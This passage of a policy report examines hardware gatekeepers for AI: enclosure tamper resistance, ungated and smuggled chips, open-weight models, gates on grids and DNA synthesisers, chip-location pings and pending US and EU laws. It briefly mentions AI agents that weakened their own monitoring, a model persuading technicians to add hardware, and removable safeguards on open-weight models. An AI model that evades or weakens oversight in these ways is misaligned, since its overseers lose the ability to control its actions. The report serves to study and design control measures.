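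Current products are hard for outsiders to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary and highly complex. The makers of the best enclosures also keep their defences secret, partly because an attacker who knows the layout can defeat them more easily. Rival states would therefore have to choose between an enclosure they can both examine, which would be easier to defeat, and one whose details neither has seen.

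The US government failed to win acceptance for the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypted telephones. The National Security Agency had designed the chip around a secret algorithm. Two US agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Privacy groups and the computer industry objected strongly. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996. FlexHEG would use open designs and divide the keys among parties that distrust each other, rather than between agencies of one government.

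Similar suspicions surfaced in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Members of the US Congress had proposed that exported AI chips should report their location. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors, and its chief security officer argued against building in any kill switch, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. A buyer in Beijing could not easily check the denial, because the design is proprietary. A state would have more reason to refuse an off-switch that its rivals openly helped to control than a chip with a suspected backdoor, unless it held some of the keys and could inspect the chips.

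### Confidence by adversary

These ratings assume that the gate's rules are correct and that the AI can't persuade a person to tamper with the hardware.

| Defence | Against the AI | Against a company that owns the hardware | Against a state that owns the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box on a cable | High, if its code is sound | None: a second cable avoids it | None |
| Seals and cameras | Not applicable: the AI can't touch the hardware | Moderate, if inspectors visit | Low to moderate for secret tampering; none for open tampering |
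| Enclaves in current Intel and AMD servers | Moderate: software flaws keep appearing | Low: researchers forged attestations with $159 of parts | Very low |
| Sealed enclosure that erases keys | High for the keys, if the software inside is sound | Moderate to high for small devices; untested on AI chips | Low: Petrie and Aarne expect states to succeed |
| Thousands of security blocks | Moderate: depends on the signatures | Promising on paper; nobody has built it | Unknown, and low if the state controls the factory |
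| Signing keys split among several parties | Moderate: depends on the cryptography | Moderate to high against theft | Moderate, if rivals hold some of the keys and the state can't forge signatures |

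## Which AI systems would a hardware gatekeeper miss?

Even a gatekeeper that its owner can't break covers only the machines that contain it. No AI chip on sale today needs a gatekeeper's approval to run a model, so a law requiring gatekeepers on all new chips would start with zero coverage. How far coverage could rise depends on how long existing chips stay useful and how easily people can run capable models on other hardware.

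### Chips already in use

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures computing power in H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Sales* database. This unit compares a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of an NVIDIA H100. In January 2026, the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to a correction that April in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, one million was about 5% of the total, which implies roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

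Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so that year added about 13 million. According to its *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much as 2025 did, the total will be a little over 50 million at the end of this year. This is a rough extrapolation, but the true figure is unlikely to be several times higher or lower.

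Some of these chips could be given a gate later, for example in a replacement network card. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so these five companies could cover most of it by agreeing to add gates. But retrofitting works only for owners who want to comply.

### How quickly gated chips would take over

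Suppose every chip sold after a certain date has a gate, and the total stock of chips starts at 50 million H100-equivalents and doubles each year.

| Years after the rule starts | Total (millions) | Gated | Ungated | Ungated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 3 | 400 | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |

The ungated share falls to an eighth, but the ungated stock stays the same size. If the total tripled each year, as it did in 2025, the share would fall to 3.7%, and the 50 million would remain. Old chips eventually fail. Epoch AI ignores this in its totals because recent sales far exceed the older stock, but after a ban on ungated chips, failures would be the main thing reducing the ungated stock. An owner who valued these chips could keep spares to replace the ones that failed.

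With the same yearly doubling, starting the rule three years later would leave 400 million ungated H100-equivalents instead of 50 million. A delay of that length is likely under Petrie and Aarne's timetable for built-in gates.

Leaks would also add to the ungated stock. If 5% of new chips escaped the rule, that stock would be 67.5 million after three years (50 million plus 5% of 350 million). It would keep growing every year, and its share of the total would never fall below 5%.

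### What a fixed stock of chips gains from better software

The same 50 million chips will be able to do more each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

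A 13-fold yearly fall in the price of an answer multiplies to about 2,200-fold over three years. The amount of work that ungated chips can do would grow by less than that, because part of the fall in price doesn't help someone who owns old chips. Some of it comes from newer chips, which deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Competition also forces AI companies to cut their profit margins, which lowers the price of an answer without reducing the computation needed to produce it.

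*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year in total. To remove the effect of profit margins, it looks at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can host them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it finds a remaining fall of about 3-fold a year, which it attributes to better algorithms.

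| Yearly gain | Over three years | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 2,197-fold | Better software, newer chips and lower margins |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | Better software only |

The lower figure is the better guide to what a fixed stock of chips gains. At that rate, the ungated chips could do about 27 times as much work of a fixed difficulty after three years. This estimate may still be too high for skills that AI has had for some time, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

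Old chips also fall behind faster in their capacity to run AI agents than in raw computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the chips that existed at the start of the year would supply 38% of the computing power at the end, but only 22% of the capacity to run agents.

The best models, meanwhile, need more computation each year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running a frontier model rises between 3- and 18-fold a year. The AI that ungated chips can run therefore gets steadily better at what AI could already do when the rule began, but falls further behind the newest systems. This makes the chips more dangerous each year for attacks that need a fixed level of skill, and less dangerous for attacks that succeed only against defenders with weaker AI.

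### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both calculations depend on guesses, and the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Trade records offer some independent support.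 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

A smuggled chip has escaped an export ban, but if it has a built-in gate, it would still need a valid licence to run. The 660,000 matter here because they have no gate. Future smuggling would add to the gap if dealers bought old ungated chips, or if buyers could remove the gates. Buyers whom no inspector can visit would have plenty of time to try. Tracking the location of chips could make smuggling harder.

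Chips that China designs and makes itself would have a gate only if China chose to include one. For now, there are few such chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the largest known AI data centre. Gatekeepers could miss more computing power if export controls loosened, or if buyers elsewhere began to prefer Chinese chips because they had no gate.

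### Many small sites

A developer could also spread a large training run over many small groups of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites that covers 44% of the world's AI computing power. The other 56% is in places that the best public database doesn't yet include, though those places aren't necessarily hidden.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that small groups of chips should be free to run anything, which would make it easier to split training across many sites. If the exemption covered groups of up to 1,000 H100-equivalents, 100 exempt sites of that size would together have as much computing power as Horinger. They would get less training done, because training requires the chips to exchange results and links between cities are much slower than links inside a building. Developers can reduce this loss by having the sites exchange results less often. Gated chips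 could count the combined computation if every site passed on its logs, but ungated chips would have no logs, so inspectors would have to find those sites some other way.

### Open-weight models on ordinary computers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not need a data-centre chip to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on benchmarks.

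The strongest open-weight models need more memory than a gaming card has, but many companies and universities own servers that can run them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put these models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. The gap is slightly longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October.

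Open-weight models have also become more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model whose parameters became public in November matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest test. A gap of a few months still matters when AI is improving this fast. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model when it came out but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

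Open-weight models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the parameters can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's own tests, the models' safeguards were barely an obstacle. The developer can't monitor or recall copies of the model.

A gatekeeper could also miss AI in phones, cars, robots and drones. Epoch AI's totals don't count these machines because they cover only dedicated AI chips from five large designers. When a phone sends a hard question to a model in a data centre, a gate there can check the answer, but it couldn't check a model running on the phone itself. Manufacturers of robots and cars could build in an action-level gate instead. Weapons are the hardest case because a drone can find its target with a cheap processor that also has many civilian uses, and an army has good reason to refuse a gate that could stop its weapons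 in a war.

### Could a graphics card check the model?

Open-weight models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so one idea is to have the GPU block any powerful model that lacks a safety certificate. An authority would test each model and sign a fingerprint of its parameters. The GPU would check that signature before running the model, much as a browser checks a website's certificate.

A website's certificate confirms who controls the address, but no existing test can confirm that a model is safe. The authority could instead certify only that a model is the version its developer released, which would keep out copies with their safeguards removed. But AISI's results suggest that even the safeguards in released versions stop little.

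The check would also reject every harmless modification, because changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint. Adapting a model to a particular task is one of the main reasons to use open weights, and some safety research depends on it. The authority could limit the check to dangerously capable models, but a GPU can't determine a model's capability from its parameters. It could measure the model's size, but small models keep catching up with what large ones could do a year earlier.

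The easiest place to put the check is the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU, because NVIDIA could add it in an update. But the GPU's owner could keep an old version of the driver or alter the new one. A check in the chip's own circuits would be harder to remove, but it would cover only new GPUs. It would also have to distinguish the tables of numbers that make up a model from the similar tables used in a weather simulation.

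NVIDIA would have little commercial reason to sell a product that rejects its customers' models, and no authority is ready to issue the certificates. The White House's voluntary reviews have so far left out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A GPU check might stop casual users from running a tampered model on new hardware, but it would do little against anyone with older cards and some technical skill.

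### What partial coverage is worth

The share of chips that gates cover can be a misleading measure of safety. If gates covered 97% of the world's computing power and missed only the smuggled chips, the other 3% would equal what xAI, a leading US developer, had at the end of 2025. Some harms need far less computing power. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model succeeded against six releases, at about $1,000 each.

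It doesn't follow that partial coverage is worthless. Suppose there are 1,000 ungated systems, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If gates covered seven-eighths of these systems and worked perfectly, 125 would remain ungated and the overall chance would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance per system, the same coverage would reduce the overall chance only from almost 100% to 72%.

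But the calculation holds only if gates cover dangerous and harmless systems at the same rate. People who plan an attack will look for an ungated machine, so the ungated eighth of the stock could account for most of the danger. Gates may therefore do little to prevent deliberate misuse until ungated machines become hard to obtain.

In accidents, the operators aren't trying to avoid the gate. Most AI runs in ordinary deployments, and most accidents probably happen there. For example, the agents that weakened their own monitoring were OpenAI's. Gates at a few large companies could prevent many failures of this kind, even if they covered no smuggled chips.

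Coverage also helps when a harm needs scale, such as running a million agents at once or training a new frontier model. The computation used to train frontier models grows about 5-fold a year, or 125-fold over three years. If a frontier training run used 1% of the ungated stock today, one three years later would need more than the whole stock for the same length of time, so the ungated chips couldn't keep up with the frontier. They could still train a model as good as today's, and for less.

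Finally, gated systems can help defend against ungated ones. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, and AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. But a repair protects nobody until it reaches users, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime, as Lee's Firefox result shows. The gate may also hinder defenders if it blocks their searches for flaws.

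Experts disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against a breach. Its head, Clem Delangue, quoted in The Next Web, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This offers some reassurance so far, but such polls would not reveal a growing risk of one rare and very large attack.

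### Putting the gate on the target

Another way to deal with uncovered AI is to put gates on the things it could damage. Like the box on the pump's cable, gates on power grids, payment systems and DNA synthesisers (machines that make DNA to order) could check every command, whether it came from a gated model, a smuggled chip, a gaming card or a person.

At a substation, the gate would calculate whether opening a switch would overload another line, and refuse if so. A payment system would add up each account's transfers and hold any that exceeded a limit. A DNA synthesiser would compare each requested sequence with a signed list of dangerous ones before making it.

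For the grid and the bank, this largely avoids the problem of hostile owners. A grid company doesn't want an attacker to black out its customers, so it has no reason to tamper with its own gatekeeper. The DNA synthesiser is an exception, because the person who orders a dangerous sequence may own the machine. The synthesiser would need the same tamper-resistant hardware as a gated AI chip, though it produces much less heat and is easier to enclose.

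A gate that checks one device at a time can miss harm spread across many. For example, an attacker might control 100,000 electric-car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts. Each charger's gate would let it switch on, because one charger is harmless, but switching them all on at once would add 700 megawatts of demand, about as much as a large power-station unit produces. Each charger could wait a random few minutes before starting, which would spread the load without having to detect the attack.

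| Harm | Would a gate at the target stop it? |
|---|---|
| A command that would overload a power line | Yes, if its model of the grid is accurate |
| A transfer above the account's limit | Yes |
| A forged bill for an ordinary amount | Rarely, since the payment looks normal |
| An order for the DNA of a known pathogen | Yes, if every synthesiser checks |
| An order for a newly designed pathogen | Not reliably, because it may resemble nothing on the list |
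| A break-in at an ordinary office | Only in part, since attackers can use permissions that staff need |
| Theft of data that someone has already copied | No |
| Propaganda or manipulation | No, because the target is a person |
| A drone that an army builds for itself | No |
| Training a more dangerous model | No, unless the chips have gates |

Gates at the target therefore work best where an AI could cause harm only through a few well-understood machines. They also don't require the agreement of the state or company that runs the AI, so a country can install them on its own grid even if its rivals refuse every limit on their chips.

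## What would laws and technical standards have to require?

Grid companies have good reason to install gates voluntarily, but companies that sell access to AI models have much less, so governments that want gates there will probably have to require them.

### What a mandate has to define

A law that only required companies to "use a gatekeeper" would be hard to enforce and easy to satisfy, since a company could comply even if a second cable bypassed the gatekeeper. The law has to settle at least five questions, which are much easier to answer for a pump than for a large language model.

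| Question | AI that runs a plant's pump | Large model that runs agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems need a gate? | Any AI that can change the pressure | Models above some level of training computation or tested ability |
| Which actions must pass it? | Every command to the pump | Everything that leaves the computer, or only risky actions such as payments |
| Who writes and signs the rules? | Engineers write them; a safety authority signs | Unsettled, because harm is hard to define and the model works in many countries |
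| Who certifies the hardware? | An accredited laboratory | Nobody yet |
| What follows a failure? | The pump drops to a safe pressure, and the owner reports the fault | The model stops, though people may depend on it |

For large models, lawmakers have usually answered the first question with a threshold for training computation, because developers can count it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists four known ways around such a threshold. A developer can train an existing model slightly further, transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, enlarge a model after training it, or use more computation when the model answers questions.

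A fixed limit also goes out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations today will take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ in three years, far below the limit. A regulator therefore needs the power to add models on other grounds. The EU law already lists some, including a model's size and autonomy.

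### Guillotine's legal layer

Mickens and colleagues add a set of laws to the hardware and software of Guillotine, their gate around the computer that runs the model. They call these laws the "policy hypervisor", and they have four main parts:

1. **Compulsory use.** Any model that poses systemic risk must run on a machine like Guillotine.
2. **Remote attestation.** A regulator's computer contacts the machine while the model is running and asks for signed evidence of its hardware and software.
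3. **In-person audits.** Inspectors check the sealed enclosures and the equipment for cutting the cables or destroying the machine. They also look for new hardware, in case the model has persuaded a technician to connect some.
4. **Reduced liability.** A company that followed best practice pays less if its model causes harm anyway. Lawyers call this a safe harbour.

The regulator would also sign the certificate that identifies each Guillotine machine to other computers. Audits would complement attestation, which a regulator can request every hour but which researchers have forged with cheap equipment. Inspectors can't visit that often, but they are harder to fool about physical tampering. The proposal doesn't specify who decides what the misbehaviour detector should block, which is likely to be the most disputed part of any such law.

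The safe harbour could backfire if any company with a gate qualified. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage to other people, and a company without a gate has a 0.5% chance of causing one each year. Its expected liability is $5 million a year. The company can buy a weak gate for $1 million a year, which cuts the chance to 0.45%, or a good one for $3.5 million a year, which cuts it to 0.1%. The table adds the price of the gate to the expected liability.

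| Choice | Full liability | Liability halved for any company with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Weak gate | $5.5 million | $3.25 million |
| Good gate | $4.5 million | $4.0 million |

Under full liability, the good gate is the cheapest choice. The safe harbour makes the weak gate cheapest, because a discount on liability is worth most to a company that is still likely to cause an accident. If only the good gate qualified, its cost advantage would be larger than under full liability. A safe harbour therefore needs a demanding certificate. Full liability, however, deters only companies that could afford to pay the $1 billion.

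### How far the EU and US have gone

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer could use a gatekeeper to reduce risk, but the Act doesn't require one.

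Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as AI used as a safety component in a water or electricity supply. People must be able to interrupt such a system with a stop button or something similar. But a stop button isn't a gate, and the Act doesn't require it to be separate hardware. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, for uses of this kind, until as late as December 2027.

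The Act also depends on figures that developers supply. Ansari finds that neither the EU, the UK nor the US has set up an independent technical check on how much computation a developer has used.

In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would do:

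- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

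None of the provisions in that account requires a hardware or software gatekeeper. The MONITOR Act might let the regulator require one as a condition of approval. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give developers a reason to buy a good gatekeeper, as in the full-liability column above, but would leave the choice to them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to make chip smuggling easier to detect, comes closer to regulating the chips themselves. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening.

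The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip exported to or moved within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The original 2025 bill allowed only 180 days. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether the chip had been illegally diverted.

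The Chip Security Act is the nearest thing to a hardware mandate in US legislation, but it doesn't require a gatekeeper. The mechanism it calls for needn't even be in the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says it could take the form of on-site audits, legal attestations (here, signed declarations by companies) or location trackers. Rehman objects that the bill calls the audits "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived. A tracker would report only where a chip is, without checking what it computes or stopping it from running. The bill also wouldn't require any mechanism for chips in American data centres.

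Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors and a former chip designer, originally planned a chip-level gate as well. He told Reuters in 2025 that his planned rules would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

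The Chip Security Act is close to passing. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence authorisation bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Negotiators released a text containing all three bills on 8 December, but both chambers still had to vote on it (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though negotiators may have changed the March wording.

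The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says the reaction of NVIDIA's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because Foster is promoting the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

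Other evidence supports Foster, though. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that favours the bill, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software for checking location is "technically feasible to develop". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 chips. But checking one cooperative chip is much easier than checking millions whose owners may be trying to cheat, so the association could be right to worry about the harder task even if it is wrong about the easier one.

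### How a ping shows where a chip can't be

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips. Its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The leading alternative is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message. Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a company in southern Malaysia, and a trusted "landmark" server is in Singapore.

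1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key and isn't a recording of an earlier one.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so if the reply takes time $t$, the chip can be no further away than

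$$d_{\max} = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and a chip there would need at least 13.3 milliseconds. The 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and everywhere further north in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres, but a cautious regulator would use the higher speed in case the smuggler had a faster radio link.

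A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. Because a slow reply may mean only that the network is busy, the server should send several pings and use the fastest reply. The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance.

All this assumes the secret key is still inside the chip. If smugglers extracted it, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. A chip that stays offline can't answer, and an inspector would have to find out why.

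The servers themselves should be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the US think tank IAPS, concluded that a software-only system was feasible and relatively inexpensive. Ansari gives its estimate as under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers. Transformer reports a later estimate from the same think tank of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the top of that range would buy only about 420 AI chips at $30,000 each. But the later estimate doesn't include the cost of staff to investigate chips that appear to be missing.

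The most detailed assessment, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, is more guarded. This September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University describes the cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial". It assessed whether five kinds of method, including video inspections and inventory software, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections passed. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, about how the two compare. The researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

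CSET expects pings to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that significant shortcomings limit their value. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government settles on one. It also wants a single body to track where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. A law on gatekeepers would need similar arrangements, because a chip's first buyer can't be held responsible for a gatekeeper that a later owner removes.

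### Standards that exist and standards that don't

A law can require a gate to be "secure", but a laboratory needs a more exact requirement to test against. Technical standards supply this detail, and some have legal force. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a high-risk system that meets the official European standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Several existing standards deal with parts of a gatekeeper.

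| Standard | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module specifications | A chip that stores keys and records of startup software | Whether anything acts on those records |
| NIST SP 800-193 | How a device protects its built-in software, detects changes and recovers | Whether the software's rules are right |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages its information-security risks | Whether any particular device works |
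| IEC 61508 | How reliable an electronic safety system must be | Mostly, whether it resists an intelligent attacker |

A company could hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and run its AI with no gate at all. IEC 61508 comes closest to what the pump needs because engineers already use it for devices that shut down dangerous machinery, but it mainly covers breakdowns and design mistakes.

No widely adopted standard defines the interface between an AI and its gate. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools, standardises how a model requests an action but doesn't require anyone to check the request. A standard for gates would have to define how to identify the device, the action and the sender, how to express a refusal, and which units a number is in. If an AI sends the pump a pressure setting of "6" with no unit, the gate may read it as 6 bar and approve it while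 the pump reads it as 6 megapascals, which is 60 bar.

A conformity test is also missing. For the pump's gate, a reasonable one would include at least these checks:

- The tester looks for any cable, radio link or maintenance port that avoids the gate.
- The tester sends commands just below, at and just above the limit, along with malformed ones.
- The tester cuts the gate's power and confirms that the pump goes to a safe state.
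- The tester tries to install unsigned rules and old rules that still have a valid signature.

Repetition alone can't show that a gate is reliable enough. To support a claim that the gate fails on fewer than one command in 10,000, with 95% confidence, it would have to pass about 30,000 random tests without a failure, because

$$0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 5\%$$

Even then, the result would apply only to commands like those tested. A hostile AI would look for unusual commands, so the laboratory would also have to analyse the code and hire people to attack it.

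It is also unclear who would do this work. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that no system exists to accredit independent auditors, even for the simpler job of checking where exported chips are. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to add work for only ten full-time government employees.

### What a government could require now

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and computing infrastructure by how close each is to being used. Some have versions at different stages, and these are the main ones.

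| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; power monitoring; physical inspections; export controls; refusing service to cloud customers; reporting of large training runs |
| Near term | Software location checks; identity checks on cloud customers; a registry of chips |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; attestation that can withstand a state; flexHEG; off-switches |
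| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' signatures; built-in limits on links between chips |

Everything in the top row either gives a regulator information or controls who gets chips and computing time. None of it checks what an AI does, and some of it works only if owners cooperate. For instance, software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested this systematically against operators who disguise their work.

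Chip-level gates are in the lower rows. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to spread widely. A law that required them immediately would in effect ban new AI chips. Ansari also argues that regulators should ask for hardware that reveals tampering, because it is unrealistic to require hardware that no state can tamper with.

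The taxonomy doesn't rate action-level gates, some of which are ready to use. Chemical plants already have independent safety systems that can override the main controller, so a government could require a fixed pressure limit wherever an AI runs a pump. Gates around whole models are less mature. A sensible law might immediately require gates on dangerous machinery, as well as reporting and inspections for large models. It might make chip-level gates compulsory only a set time after an independent laboratory had certified one.

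### The case against a mandate

**Cost** is hard to judge from the official estimates. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act would cost the government $12 million up to 2031 and that its private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million a year. But under US budget rules, conditions on an export licence don't count as a mandate, so the second figure leaves out most of what companies would spend on the mechanisms. Certification also costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, which would favour today's leading developers. Governments could reduce this burden by certifying a gate once for everyone who buys it.

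In 2025 industry groups asked for a full review of the technology before any legislation. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the groups want proof that tracking works worldwide but oppose the deployment that would provide it. This argument is reasonable for location checks, where a failure means a smuggler goes undetected. It is less convincing for off-switches, which should go through a long trial first because a mistake could shut down hospitals' computers.

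**Concentration of power** is a stronger objection to gates than to tracking. An authority that signs the rules for every large model could ban criticism of the government as easily as instructions for a weapon. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one party disable chips remotely. Dividing the signing keys helps protect against one rogue signer, but not against a government that controls all the signers. A law could also restrict the rules to listed harms, require the authority to publish them and let companies challenge them in court, but these protections depend on courts that can overrule the government.

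**Privacy** depends on what the gate receives. A ping reveals a chip's greatest possible distance from a server but none of the data the chip is processing. The CAIS Action Fund says audits could replace pings at sites that stay offline. The pump's gate receives only pressures and commands. Guillotine's hypervisor, however, can read everything that goes into or out of a model, including people's medical questions and companies' plans. A mandate for such gates would need to strictly limit what they record and who can read it.

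The last objection is that **buyers could turn to suppliers without gates**. Transformer describes the worry that foreign governments would distrust tracked American chips and buy Huawei's instead. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace NVIDIA's, so the United States has some room to impose conditions. That advantage will shrink if Chinese production grows, which may happen before chip-level gates are ready.

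A law that requires certified gates on power grids and banks avoids this problem, because it applies whichever chip the AI runs on.

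## How could compliance be checked when an actor wants to cheat?

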